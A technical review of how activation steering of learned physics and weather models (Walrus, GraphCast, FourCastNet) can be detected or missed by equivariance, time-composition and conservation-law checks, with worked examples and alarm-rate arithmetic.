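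| Network | Shallow water | Weather, 1 day ahead | Weather, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClimaX | 0.85 | 0.79 | 1.0 |
| FourCastNet | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| SFNO, which represents fields as waves on a sphere | 0.00095 | 0.095 | 0.15 |
| Li and colleagues' own network | 0.0000008 | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |

Rotating the globe changes ClimaX's three-day forecast by as much as the size of the forecast itself. SFNO does much better but is still far from exact. Li and colleagues trace its error to aliasing, in which a nonlinear operation at each grid point creates detail too fine for the grid, and that detail appears as a false coarse pattern that depends on the orientation. Their own network avoids this by using an operation whose fine detail they can filter out exactly.

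As with residuals, only a change from the unsteered baseline, measured on the same inputs with the same transformations, can point to steering. A steering pattern that added 0.05 to ClimaX's baseline of 0.79 might go unnoticed. The same increase would be obvious in the exactly equivariant network, but the check would miss a steering vector that respected the rotation, however strong it was.

The baseline must also match the length of the run. In *Dandelion*, Muser, Abati and Dokmanić (2026) simulated jets on a sphere in six orientations, rotated the results back and measured their spread. For one transformer, the spread in vorticity rose from 0.027 after one step to 0.29 after 20. Even the reference simulations had a spread of 0.0087, because rotating a field and recomputing its vorticity on a grid introduces small errors. SFNO had a spread of 0.12 after one step, because its design guarantees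 symmetry only for quantities without a direction, such as temperature, and the data included wind components.

Training data can shift the baseline as well. When *PEAR* (2025), another weather model, was trained on data sampled at different times, its equivariance error under rotation about the poles rose for surface winds but hardly changed for pressure and temperature. A single threshold therefore will not work for all variables.

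A model with a higher equivariance error does not necessarily make worse forecasts. Li and colleagues rebuilt SFNO one component at a time. A new core more than halved its squared forecast error, from 187.7 to 81.5, but only reduced the equivariance error from 0.095 to 0.067. A later change to the nonlinear operation reduced the equivariance error almost tenfold, to 0.0072, but made the forecasts slightly worse (80.7, compared with 77.9), though that last figure comes from a single training run. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) studied a network that predicts the energies of and forces on atoms in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*. They found that the equivariance error was typically 10% of the prediction error for energies and 31% for forces, so the symmetry check did not detect most of the prediction error.

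### Equivariance error on unfamiliar inputs

A learned symmetry should hold best where training data was plentiful. *How simple can you go* (2025) reports this pattern for a network that predicts forces in molecules. The network's equivariance error was small on structures like those in training (0.058 kilocalories per mole per ångström) and larger on others. If steering gives later layers inputs unlike those in training, the equivariance error might rise for that reason rather than because of the steering pattern's shape.

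Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, turned this idea into a detector of unfamiliar images. They took a diffusion model trained on photographs of faces, which estimates how to change a noisy image to make it more probable. Their score measures how much that estimate changes when they flip, rotate or shift the image and then undo the transformation. They also proved an upper bound on the error:

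error² at x ≤ 2 × (error² at the nearest familiar point) + 8L²d²

where d is the distance to that point and L limits how fast the network's output can change. The bound requires that finding the nearest familiar point commutes with the transformations. If the error on familiar inputs is close to zero, a large error at x then implies that x is some distance away.

An input can lie far from the familiar ones without producing a large equivariance error. Rouzoumka and colleagues also state a lower bound under which the error would have to grow with distance, but it cannot be right as stated. Some networks that meet all its conditions are exactly equivariant everywhere, so their error is zero at any distance.

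With faces as the normal class, the detector's AUROC rounded to 1.00 against each of three other image collections. Its average over nine pairs of collections was 0.908, slightly below two other methods that used the same diffusion model (0.928 and 0.918). It scored 0.554, hardly better than chance, at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs of everyday things. Detecting a mildly steered activation may be more like telling these two collections apart than like telling faces from other images.

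To try the method on steering, an engineer could transform the steered activation and run only the later layers. The pattern would then move with everything else, so the check would not flag its shape. This works only if the engineer knows how the transformation acts on that layer, which is easy for shifts on a grid and harder for rotations.

### One long step or two short ones

Some simulators accept any time step, and this allows a check that compares a network with itself in time. If G(u, t) is the predicted state a time t after u, then one step of length s + t should match a step of s followed by one of t:

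composition error = ‖G(G(u, s), t) − G(u, s + t)‖ / ‖G(u, s + t)‖

Shikhman (2026), in *Semigroup Consistency as a Diagnostic for Learned Physics Simulators*, gives two conditions for the test. The laws must not change over time, so an atmospheric model with day and night would need to include the hour in its state. The state must also contain everything that determines the future. A shallow-water simulator that receives only the surface height, without the water's motion, may fail the test because of the missing information.

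Steering can break the rule because splitting one step into two applies the steering twice. Suppose a box holds 40 kilograms of gas and steering adds 2 kilograms at every call to the network. One ten-second step gives 42 kilograms, and two five-second steps give 44. If the steering instead added 0.2 kilograms per simulated second, both calculations would give 42 and the composition test would pass, although a mass budget would still reveal the added gas.

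Many simulators have only one step length and reach later times by repeating it. The time-composition test cannot reveal a fault in these simulators, because two steps followed by three are the same five calls as three followed by two. The composition error is therefore zero by construction, even when an engineer adds the same steering vector at every call.

*PDECheck* (Shikhman, 2026) describes a program that runs this test on trained simulators. The program also measures prediction error, rates of change, energy, mass budgets and responses to small disturbances, and it checks constraints such as positive density. Shikhman put four defects into an otherwise exact simulation of a substance that drifts and spreads, to see which of them each check would catch.

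| Defect | Prediction error | Composition error | Mass-budget error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ever changes | 7.3% | 0 | 0 |
| The substance spreads four times too fast | 5.5% | 0 | 0 |
| New substance appears at a steady rate | 7.9% | 0 | 3.8% |
| The clock runs fast, and more so over longer steps | 0.9% | 0.44% | 0 |

The composition test flagged only the most accurate of the four. The other three passed because they follow wrong laws consistently, as a steered simulator might.

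Trained networks with similar prediction errors also had different composition errors. Shikhman trained some networks on prediction alone and others with an added penalty for composition error, then matched them for accuracy on advection, in which a pattern drifts without changing shape. The penalty reduced the composition error from 0.231% to 0.156%, while the prediction error was 0.227% without it and 0.260% with it. After four full-length steps, the networks with the penalty were less accurate, with an error of 1.025% compared with 0.890%. In another experiment, Shikhman distorted the time input of a heat network in two ways. Both distortions gave the same final states, with an error of about 1%, but their composition errors differed by a factor of 11.

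Shikhman's earlier study found a more encouraging rank correlation of 0.635 between composition error and error over long runs, across two equations and several networks, but pooling different equations can inflate such a figure. In *PDECheck* the pooled correlation was 0.84, but within single equations it was 0.46 for advection, 0.09 for heat and 0.06 for Burgers' equation. The last two are indistinguishable from zero. Comparing two simulators' composition errors on the same equation may therefore reveal little about which one forecasts better.

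### Noether's theorem and its conditions

Physics links symmetries to conservation laws, and it would be convenient if checking one could replace checking the other. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that every continuous symmetry of a system's action has a matching conserved quantity. The action is a number computed from a system's whole history, and the histories that actually occur are those for which small changes leave this number the same to first order. Momentum is conserved if the action does not depend on where the system is, angular momentum if it does not depend on the system's orientation, and energy if it does not depend on when the motion happens.

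Noether's theorem applies only to systems that have an action and a continuous symmetry. *Generalizing Convolutional Neural Networks for Equivariance to Lie Groups* (2020) notes that discrete symmetries, such as quarter turns, have no corresponding conservation law. A network that maps one state to the next usually has no action. For example, a network could move every particle correctly but multiply all velocities by 0.9 at each step. Its equivariance error would be zero because it treats all positions and directions alike, yet the particles would lose 10% of their momentum and 19% of their kinetic energy per step.

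Some networks used in molecular simulation predict the forces on atoms directly. *The dark side of the forces* (2024) explains that this does not enforce conservation of energy, even when the network is equivariant. *Equivariant Spherical Transformer for Efficient Molecular Modeling* (2025) measured both properties in such a network. Its forces were off by only 0.578 millielectronvolts per ångström under rotation, but they scored 0.464 on a test of whether they could come from any energy function, where a conservative force would score zero.

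Conservation does follow if the network predicts an energy and the program computes forces from its slope. *Machine-Learned Potentials for Solvation Modeling* (2025) explains that if the energy depends only on the distances and angles between atoms, the forces add up to zero, which conserves momentum. Steering such a network with the same vector at every atom and every moment leaves the energy dependent only on distances and angles, so the simulation still conserves momentum. It also conserves total energy as the steered network defines it, apart from small time-stepping errors. A steering vector that doubled the length of every chemical bond would therefore pass both checks.

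## What a broken or satisfied invariant proves

### Pushes that no check registers

The stretched molecule passes because momentum and energy fix little of its state. The state of a 100-atom molecule consists of 600 numbers, three for each atom's position and three for its velocity. Fixing the total momentum removes three dimensions and fixing the energy removes one, which leaves 596. In general, Lu, Dangovski and Soljačić (2022) explain in *Discovering Conservation Laws using Optimal Transport and Manifold Learning*, k independent conserved quantities confine a system of d dimensions to a surface of d − k dimensions. A push along that surface changes none of the k quantities.

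The same count applies to activations. If a layer has 4,096 numbers and a monitor runs ten checks on the output, small pushes in at least 4,086 independent directions leave all ten results unchanged. A random push typically has about 5% of its length, or √(10/4,096), in the directions that affect the checks.

Incompressibility is a much stricter law, with one constraint for every cell of the grid. But a two-dimensional flow has two velocity components per cell, so about half of the directions remain blind. They are easy to construct. Take any smooth function ψ, called a stream function, and set

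u = ∂ψ/∂y, v = −∂ψ/∂x

The divergence is ∂²ψ/∂x∂y − ∂²ψ/∂y∂x, which is zero for any ψ. Choosing ψ = A exp(−(x² + y²)/2) gives a vortex around the origin. A steered simulator could add this vortex to any incompressible flow, at any strength A, and the result would still pass the incompressibility test. Some networks output a stream function by design, so they pass the test however they are steered, and it can't detect errors in their output. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (Sha, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) cites one such network by Richter-Powell and colleagues.

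Detecting the vortex requires the momentum equation and at least two frames. In two dimensions, the equation implies that the fluid's local rate of spin can only travel with the flow and spread out, unless a force or a wall adds more spin. The new vortex has a spin of 2A at its centre, so if it appears between two frames of a calm flow, the peak spin jumps from about zero to 2A, which violates this constraint. No law forbids a vortex that is present from the first frame, because it is part of the starting state.

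Averages cause another kind of miss. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) points out that a simulator trained on squared error tends towards the average of the possible outcomes, a smooth field that may match no true trajectory.

Any linear law that holds for two states also holds for their average. For example, averaging a clockwise vortex with an equally strong anticlockwise one gives still water, with the right mass and zero divergence. Similarly, the car that straight-line steering put in two places would pass a check that only added up dark pixels, if each copy were half as dark.

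In other directions, a large error barely changes the residual. *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make a low residual a poor guide to accuracy in ill-conditioned systems. Suppose an error of 1 in some direction produces a residual of only 0.001. An error of 0.001 produces the same residual in a direction where error and residual are equal. Jabbary and Ghanavati cite a result by Hillebrecht and Unger that bounds the error by the residual times a stability constant. In this example the constant would have to be at least 1,000, so even a small residual would guarantee little.

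As with the lopsided box of gas, making a state satisfy a law again does not undo the damage. *The Alpha–Omega Problem in the Assessments of Atmospheric Power* (2026) notes that a correction can balance the mass budget of a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather from a physical model and observations, without recovering the original error in the wind.

### A pendulum with more energy

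A frictionless pendulum one metre long, with a mass of one kilogram, has the energy

E = ½(angular speed)² + 9.8(1 − cos θ) joules

where θ is its angle from the vertical. Released from rest at 30 degrees, it has 1.3 joules, and at 60 degrees it has 4.9. Each energy has its own orbit, or in the terms of *AI Poincaré* (2020), the conservation law slices the space of states into a family of surfaces. Steering that moves the pendulum from the 30-degree orbit to the 60-degree one leaves it in a lawful state. If its energy then stays at 4.9 joules, it breaks no law. If the energy drifts to 4.6 after the steering has stopped, it does. A monitor that compared the energy before and after the push would raise an alarm every time the steering worked.

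The formula for the energy can also be out of date. *From Data to Laws* (Ray, 2026) describes a method for finding conservation laws when springs differ in stiffness k and mass m between runs. The conserved energy is p²/2m + ½kq², where q is position and p is momentum, so no formula with fixed values of k and m works for every spring. Suppose steering stiffens a simulated spring from k = 1 to k = 1.5, with m = 1 and a swing of 1 in each direction. The energy computed with the old stiffness varies between 0.5 and 0.75, while the energy computed with the new stiffness stays at 0.75. The alarm correctly indicates that the spring has changed, but the simulation still obeys a conservation law. An engineer can check for this by fitting k to the steered run and testing again. This would help answer whether Fear and colleagues' steered simulator follows a modified but consistent physics, a question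 they left open.

### Steering as an outside force

Let G be one ordinary step of a simulator and F the difference that steering makes to that step. A steered run then follows

x(t + 1) = G(x(t)) + F(x(t))

which has the same form as a system with an outside force. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, added such a term to the output of Pangu-Weather, a network that forecasts global weather. In one experiment they warmed part of the tropical atmosphere by 0.1 degrees a day, which amounts to about 9.5 watts per square metre at the centre of the region. An exact energy budget would show that surplus at every step. Yet over 20 days the network produced the winds and planetary waves that theory predicts for tropical heating. The unbalanced budget would have recorded the experimenters' heating and nothing else.

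Reanalyses show the same effect in real budgets. ERA5, the reanalysis that most learned weather models train on, repeatedly adjusts a physical model towards observations. *ACE2* (2024) explains that an adjustment can change the humidity without matching evaporation or rain, so the moisture budget fails to close. The gap reaches about 0.5 millimetres of water a day at some steps, though it averages less than 0.005. *FlowCast-ODE* (2025) reports jumps in ERA5's atmospheric energy at the boundaries between the 12-hour windows in which the system takes in observations, so an energy check in effect shows when the adjustments happened.

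Counting the steering as a source does not solve the problem. If an engineer adds the mass in F to the budget, the steered step balances exactly as well as the ordinary step G, no matter how destructive F is.

### Steer, release, then test

A cleaner design separates the push from the test:

1. Steer the simulator for a fixed number of steps, say ten.
2. Switch the steering off and let the simulator run for another 50.
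3. Measure residuals and drift over those 50 steps only.
4. Compare them with unsteered runs of the same length, ideally from similar states.

For the pendulum, a good comparison is an unsteered run that starts at 60 degrees. A comparison is needed because learned simulators can fail without steering. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) describes a network that explained 98% of the variance in a single step but crashed the full simulation within two steps.

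The result depends on how soon after release the test begins. Hakim and Masanam lowered the height of one pressure surface by 100 metres in a patch of the atmosphere without adding the winds that normally accompany such a low. After an hour, air was flowing straight towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After six hours, it was circling the low, close to the usual balance of wind and pressure, and the low was only 58 metres deep. (The run was not entirely free, because a constant correction held the average climate steady throughout.) A balance check would have failed at the start and might well have passed six hours later. The error does not always shrink with time. In the physics-based simulations of *A one-step blended soundproof-compressible model with balanced data assimilation* (2021), inserting wind data set off sound waves, and the resulting error stayed about the same size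 for the rest of the run.

A clean continuation may also mean that the network has discarded the steered state. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of the weather network FourCastNet on data without strong tropical cyclones, then started forecasts from strong ones. The real storms intensified, but the forecast storms weakened towards the intensities in the training data. By contrast, *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) made small changes to the initial state of Hurricane Fiona, and a weather model then produced a storm with a track like Hurricane Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, which is unprecedented but physically plausible.

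The number of steered steps also matters, because repeated pushes can do damage that one push does not. In *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024), every purely learned weather model tested became unstable within four weeks of repeated corrections towards real observations.

Releasing a language model from steering is harder because the model keeps a cache of vectors computed from earlier tokens. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) edit this cache once, after the prompt, and then generate text normally. They argue that this avoids the compounding that occurs when engineers steer at every token. But each later token still draws on the edited cache, so the influence continues. It also continues if an engineer stops ordinary activation steering halfway through an answer, because the steered vectors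 are still in the cache. Deleting the cache and recomputing it from the text removes those vectors, but the text they produced remains.

### Alarms without damage

Some violations are already present in the unsteered model. In *The Symbol of the Surrogate*, Patel (2026) trained networks on the output of numerical solvers with known errors, and in a simple drift problem the networks reproduced those errors almost completely. Weather networks trained on ERA5 have a similar problem, because ERA5 does not strictly conserve mass or energy (*WIND*, 2026). Sha and colleagues measured an energy imbalance of around 10¹⁶ watts in an unconstrained version of FuXi, a weather network, or roughly 20 watts per square metre over the whole globe. That is twice the peak heating in the tropical experiment. They add that forecasts can break conservation laws and still be accurate.

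Other alarms come from errors in the check itself. It may ignore the boundary, as in the pipe example, or assume the wrong numerical method. Jung and Kim found that an equation built for one time-stepping scheme can remain biased, even without noise, when a different scheme generated the data.

An invariant may also break because the engineer's intervention itself violates it. Hakim and Masanam removed all water vapour from the air around a developing simulated hurricane, and the storm decayed, as a dry storm should. A moisture budget that spanned the change would show a huge loss of water, even though the network responded sensibly. Researchers also break a rule on purpose when they put a board-game model into an illegal position.

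Sun and colleagues provide an unusually direct test of whether a broken invariant reveals an unfamiliar state. In a tropical cyclone, the inward pressure force approximately balances the centrifugal force and the effect of the Earth's rotation. They checked this balance in forecasts of 20 Category 5 storms, using FourCastNets trained with and without strong cyclones. The storms in ERA5 obeyed it. Both sets of forecasts broke it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and any difference between them was within the uncertainty. The networks trained on strong storms predicted their intensity far better, but their winds and pressures were no more consistent. An alarm based on this balance would therefore not show whether a storm was familiar to the network. The study covers only one type of network and one law, and it compares networks with different training data instead of measuring activations.

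### How often an alarm is right

Even a good check can be wrong most of the time it fires. Suppose that 1% of steered runs are broken, and that a check detects 95% of broken runs and flags 5% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 are broken and the check catches 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound runs. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are right, or 16%. The general formula, which *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies to detectors of AI-generated images, is

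share of alarms that are right = πD / (πD + (1 − π)q)

where π is the share of broken runs, D the detection rate and q the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be right, q would have to fall to about 1%. Axelsson (1999) made the same point about detecting computer intrusions, which are so rare that a useful system might need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as detectors of faulty citations, about 24 of every 25 citations that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms if 2% were faulty.

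The same check is much more useful when steering is strong. If 30% of runs are broken, 89% of its alarms are correct. A pass is informative in both cases. Even if 1% of runs are broken, only about 1 in 1,900 runs that pass is broken.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table assumes that each check has the same error rates as before and that 1% of runs are broken.

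| Rule for raising an alarm | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check fires | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| Both fire, with independent errors | 90% | 0.25% | 78% |
| Both fire, and the second repeats 60% of the first's false alarms | 90% | 3% | 23% |
| Both fire, with identical errors | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| Either fires, with independent errors | 99.75% | 9.75% | 9% |

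Combining detectors carelessly can produce more false alarms than using one of them alone. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, a combined image detector had 9.4 times the false-alarm rate of one of its components. If 1% of images were synthetic, 13% of the combined detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 57% of the single detector's.

Physical checks often share errors. Residuals for mass and momentum both rely on derivatives estimated on the same grid, so small but valid vortices can raise both. A fluid's total kinetic energy needs no spatial derivatives, so it is a better check to pair with either residual. An engineer can use unsteered runs to measure how often two checks give false alarms together. In 2,000 of these runs, a check with a 5% false-alarm rate fires about 100 times, enough to estimate how often the second check also fires.

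### What makes an invariant informative

An informative invariant holds closely on normal runs, depends on what the network computes from the steered layer, and breaks under the kind of damage steering is likely to do.

The total mass of dry air meets the first criterion well. In the unconstrained FuXi, it varied by about 10¹⁴ kilograms out of 5 × 10¹⁸, or 0.002%, so a change of 0.1% would stand out. The balance between wind and pressure in FourCastNet's cyclones meets the criterion poorly, because the network violates that balance even without steering.

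The second requirement rules out laws that later steps enforce. Sha and colleagues also built a version of FuXi that rescales the air temperature after the network's last layer to balance the energy budget. This reduced the imbalance from around 10¹⁶ watts to around 10⁹. An engineer can test whether a quantity depends on the steered layer at all by pushing that layer hard in many directions and checking whether the quantity changes.

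Whether damage would change the invariant depends on the purpose of the steering. For an engineer who adds vortices to a sealed, unforced fluid, kinetic energy is a better check than mass, because friction can only reduce it, so any rise after release violates physical law. For cyclones, the total mass of dry air is nearly useless despite its precision, because a forecast can turn a Category 5 storm into a Category 3 one, as FourCastNet's did, without creating or destroying any air.

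## Experiments that steered physics, weather and video models

### Vortices in Walrus

The vortices that Fear and colleagues added to Walrus's predictions are a good test case because the fluid obeys known equations. They derived all three steering vectors from simulations of shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other and sometimes roll up into vortices. They recorded Walrus's activations after the last of its 40 blocks, just before the decoder turns them into velocities and pressures. The vortex vector is the mean activation for flows with vortices minus the mean for smooth flows. The diffusion vector comes from comparing flows in which a dye spreads quickly with flows in which it spreads slowly, and the speed vector comes from comparing identical simulations sampled at two frame rates.

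They added a vector Δ at every position and every step,

h' = h + α‖h‖²Δ/‖Δ‖²

and then rescaled the result to the original length of h. Under this formula a shorter Δ gives a longer push. If Δ is half as long as the activation, a strength of 0.4 adds a vector 80% as long as the activation, so equal strengths can mean quite different pushes for different concepts.

Subtracting the vortex vector from a flow with two vortices gradually smoothed them away. This alone would be weak evidence that the vector controls vortices, because Walrus predicts the change from one step to the next, and steering that set those changes to zero would also have preserved the smooth starting state. Adding the vector to a smooth flow is a harder test. Strengths of about 0.1 to 0.4 produced slight disturbances and the beginnings of rotation, and strengths of about 0.4 to 0.5 produced well-formed vortices. The diffusion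 vector blurred the boundary between the fluids when added and sharpened it when subtracted. The speed vector made a vortex form earlier or later.

Fear and colleagues' vectors also worked in systems they did not come from. In a compressible gas, the vortex vector added rotation along shock fronts, where vortices would be expected, and the speed vector made the shocks move faster. In a simulated chemical reaction, which has no fluid to rotate, the vortex vector turned small moving spots into spirals. In a fluid heated from below, the vector averaged over space strengthened convection when added and weakened it when subtracted. The full spatial pattern strengthened convection whether it was added or subtracted, and created large zones of high and low pressure.

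Averaging generally gave more natural-looking but weaker results in shear flow too. The averaged vector at a strength of 0.7 produced a smaller, less well-formed vortex than the full pattern did at 0.2. Weak steering was enough when the starting flow was already about to form vortices. A flow far from that point needed strong steering, and by the time a vortex appeared, if one did, the pressure and vertical velocity were "completely distorted and unphysical".

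Fear and colleagues say that whether their steered flows are physical is an open problem. They thought the changes to the different fields looked consistent with one another, but they judged this from images and did not measure any conservation law, symmetry or equation residual. They also note that it is hard to define a plausible result when the aim is to add something that does not belong in the flow. The question is more pressing because they steered after the last block, so only the decoder processed the change within the same step. Walrus could make physical adjustments only after it received its own steered output as input.

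### Checks that would suit the steered flow

Some checks do not require anyone to decide how the steered flow ought to look. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, give the equations behind the same shear-flow data. The fluid is incompressible and no outside force acts on it, so taking the divergence of the momentum equation gives

∇²p = 2(∂u/∂x · ∂v/∂y − ∂u/∂y · ∂v/∂x)

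This equation relates the pressure p to the horizontal and vertical velocities u and v within a single frame. In the core of a vortex rotating at rate Ω, the right-hand side is 2Ω² whichever way the vortex turns, so the pressure is lowest in the middle. When Fear and colleagues steered with the full pattern at strengths of 0.2 and −0.2, the pressure and the vertical velocity each changed in opposite ways at the two strengths. Such changes can satisfy the equation for a weak disturbance in a strong shear, but not for a vortex that dominates the flow around it. The equation's residual would show whether the steered frames obeyed it.

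Enstrophy, the square of the fluid's local spin summed over the whole region, provides a check over time because in this flow it can only fall. A natural vortex gathers spin that the sliding layers already had, so it needs no extra enstrophy, but if the decoder just added a vortex on top of a smooth flow, enstrophy would probably rise.

Either check needs an unsteered baseline. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found no visible differences between Walrus's single-step predictions and the reference simulation, but the predictions' energy spectrum had too little energy at intermediate scales and too much at small ones. Enstrophy gives small scales extra weight, so Walrus might fail an enstrophy check even without steering. Judging steered flows by eye could also miss such errors.

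A baseline should also allow for the size of the change. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) propose a suitable control for networks that each solve one equation. They remove an SAE feature and measure the change in the equation's residual as

log₁₀(squared residual after removal / squared residual before)

They then compare it with the effect of removing other features that change the solution by the same overall amount. An equivalent test for Walrus would compare the vortex vector with random vectors that alter the flow just as much. If both raised the residual equally, the vortex vector would be no more unphysical than a random change of the same size.

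### A stronger hurricane in GraphCast

The most direct test of whether steering breaks physical laws comes from a weather model. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) steered GraphCast, a Google DeepMind network that forecasts the weather in six-hour steps. GraphCast holds 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points on a mesh around the globe and updates them through 16 layers. They trained an SAE on the eighth layer and searched its 4,096 features for one that marks tropical cyclones. The best was feature 3243, with an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. A detector that found every cyclone point and nothing else would score 1.

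To steer, they multiplied the feature's activation a by 1 + γ and left everything else unchanged, including the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. This amounts to

h' = h + γad

where d is the feature's direction. Unlike the vectors in Walrus, this push adapts to the weather. It is zero wherever the feature is inactive, and largest where the feature is most active.

MacMillan and Ouellette started a forecast of Hurricane Ida on 28 August 2021, as the storm began to intensify rapidly, and applied the push at each of 40 steps covering ten days. They tried γ values of −0.5, −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. Higher values gave stronger winds and lower central pressure. At 0.5 the storm grew out of control, which they call "a runaway and unphysical response". At all the other settings it kept roughly to its usual path and died out over land. Feedback may have caused the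 runaway, because a stronger storm activates the feature more and the multiplication then adds a larger push.

They checked the steered forecasts against three equations. Conservation of mass requires

∇·**v** + ∂ω/∂p = 0

where **v** is the horizontal wind, p is pressure and ω is the rate at which rising or sinking air changes pressure. The second equation is hydrostatic balance, from which ERA5 itself can deviate by about 0.1 kelvin halfway up the atmosphere. The third is the balance between wind and pressure in a cyclone, which FourCastNet broke near the centre of storms even without steering:

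g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

Here Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the eye, v the speed of the circling wind, g the strength of gravity, and f a number that depends on latitude.

MacMillan and Ouellette found that the steered forecasts largely conserved mass and maintained hydrostatic balance, and that the wind and pressure around the eye stayed in balance at intermediate values of γ. Moderate steering therefore produced a hurricane that differed from the one in the unsteered forecast but still largely obeyed the laws they tested.

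The wind balance is the most convincing part of this result. Mass conservation and hydrostatic balance are linear, so if a storm and the calm air around it both satisfy them, doubling the storm's every departure from calm gives a storm that satisfies them too. A network that only scaled up those departures would therefore pass both checks. The wind balance is harder to satisfy because it contains v². At 29 degrees north and 50 kilometres from the eye, a wind of 50 metres per second requires the pressure surface to slope by about 5.5 metres per kilometre. A wind of 60 requires 7.8, so a 20% stronger wind needs a 42% steeper slope. If steering had multiplied both the wind and the slope by 1.2, the slope would have supported a wind of only about 55.

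Another study suggests that GraphCast had to coordinate several parts of the storm to keep this balance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 205 cyclones without steering in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*. They found that a cyclone's position, intensity and pressure structure each relate to multiple features, and that only a small subset relates strongly to both position and pressure structure. Scaling one feature therefore probably changes only part of the storm's representation, and later layers or steps must adjust the rest to match. MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether the balance reflects what the feature represents or GraphCast's ability to repair itself. If GraphCast does repair itself, a monitor would raise fewer alarms.

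The experiment provides less evidence about how well these checks detect bad steering. MacMillan and Ouellette set no alarm threshold, and the one clearly broken storm was obvious from its wind speed. They show the full analysis only for Ida, but report that the other cyclones they tried responded similarly to steering.

### Seven storms and a matched control

GraphCast tends to make rapidly strengthening cyclones too weak, which gives an engineer a practical reason to steer it. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used the same SAE on seven such storms, including Ida, Haiyan and Patricia. They picked one feature associated with rising air, which they call the convection feature, and one associated with low-level spin. They scaled only the part of each feature's activation above its normal level a_normal, taken from storm-free days at the same place and time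 of year:

a' = a + (α − 1) max(a − a_normal, 0)

A strength of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the excess, and 2 doubles it. They applied this scaling within 1,500 kilometres of the storm's starting position, every six hours for four days.

Removing the excess weakened the storms. The median loss of deepening (the fall in central pressure as a storm strengthens) was 2.5 hectopascals for the convection feature and 3.0 for the spin feature, compared with less than 0.1 for control features that fire about as often worldwide. This control is weaker than it sounds, because inside the storms the control features fired at about 2% of the level of the convection group, so removing their excess hardly changed the activations. Gu and Last also tested random directions of the same size as the convection push, a fairer control for size, but only for a group of three convection features.

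Amplifying the features brought the forecasts closer to ERA5. With the best strength for each storm, the convection feature reduced pressure error by a median of 51% and the spin feature by 42%. A forecaster would not know the best strength in advance, so Gu and Last also chose the strength for each storm using only the other six storms.

| Forecast | Median pressure error, hPa |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.4 |
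| Convection feature, best strength for each storm | 2.4 |
| Convection feature, strength chosen on other storms | 7.4 |
| Spin feature, strength chosen on other storms | 2.5 |
| Simple correction, using the average error of the other storms | 2.3 |

The convection feature lost its advantage, but the spin feature did not. For Haishen, the convection strength chosen on the other storms was 2.5, which raised the error from 4.9 to 12.9 hectopascals. The simple correction did slightly better than the spin feature, though it changes only the reported pressure. Gu and Last argue that steering has the advantage of changing the whole storm consistently, but they did not test this with a conservation law or force balance. They also measured error against ERA5, whose central pressures for these storms are more than 40 hectopascals too high.

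Typhoon Haishen would be a useful case for an invariant check. At the highest steering strength, its pressure error more than tripled, but nobody has reported whether its winds still balanced its pressure. If they did, the predicted storm would be very inaccurate but still physically consistent, and the check would pass it.

### A feature tied to the mesh

Gu and Last also examined features that follow GraphCast's mesh instead of the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette had noticed such features in their SAE. To identify them, Gu and Last rotated the input weather by 45, 90, 135, 180 and 270 degrees of longitude, and computed

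s = (correlation if the pattern stays put) − (correlation if it moves with the weather)

A feature would score 0.8, for example, if its activations after a rotation correlated at 0.9 with the original activations at the same mesh points and at 0.1 with the original activations shifted along with the weather. Gu and Last excluded angles at which a feature's pattern looks the same as before the rotation. Six features scored at least 0.5 at every remaining angle.

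Removing one of these features raised the global error in two-day forecasts of the height of the 500-hectopascal surface by 1.5 metres, or 19%. Removing a different feature with similar coverage had almost no effect. The result varied between weather variables, and many other mesh-locked features mattered less.

The experiment shows that an unsteered network can depend on an activation pattern that breaks a symmetry. Removing the pattern made the forecast worse, even though a pattern that stays fixed to the mesh while the weather moves looks like an artefact worth removing. A monitor that treated every such pattern as a sign of damage would therefore raise false alarms on ordinary forecasts.

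### A drifting wake and a heavier Z boson

When fluid flows past a cylinder, vortices break away from alternate sides. A network that simulates the flow may get their shape right but their timing increasingly wrong. In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) corrected the timing by finding pairs of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that rise and fall like a sine and a cosine, and rotating each pair by a smoothly changing angle. Rotation in SAE space reduced the squared error by 26.1%, compared with 16.0% for PCA directions and 4.1% for the raw activations. Scaling, shifting or clamping single features had effects ranging from none to severe damage.

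The target in this experiment was the network's own predicted flow, shifted in time. A close match therefore shows that steering restored the timing, but the target would also contain any violations of physical law in the original prediction.

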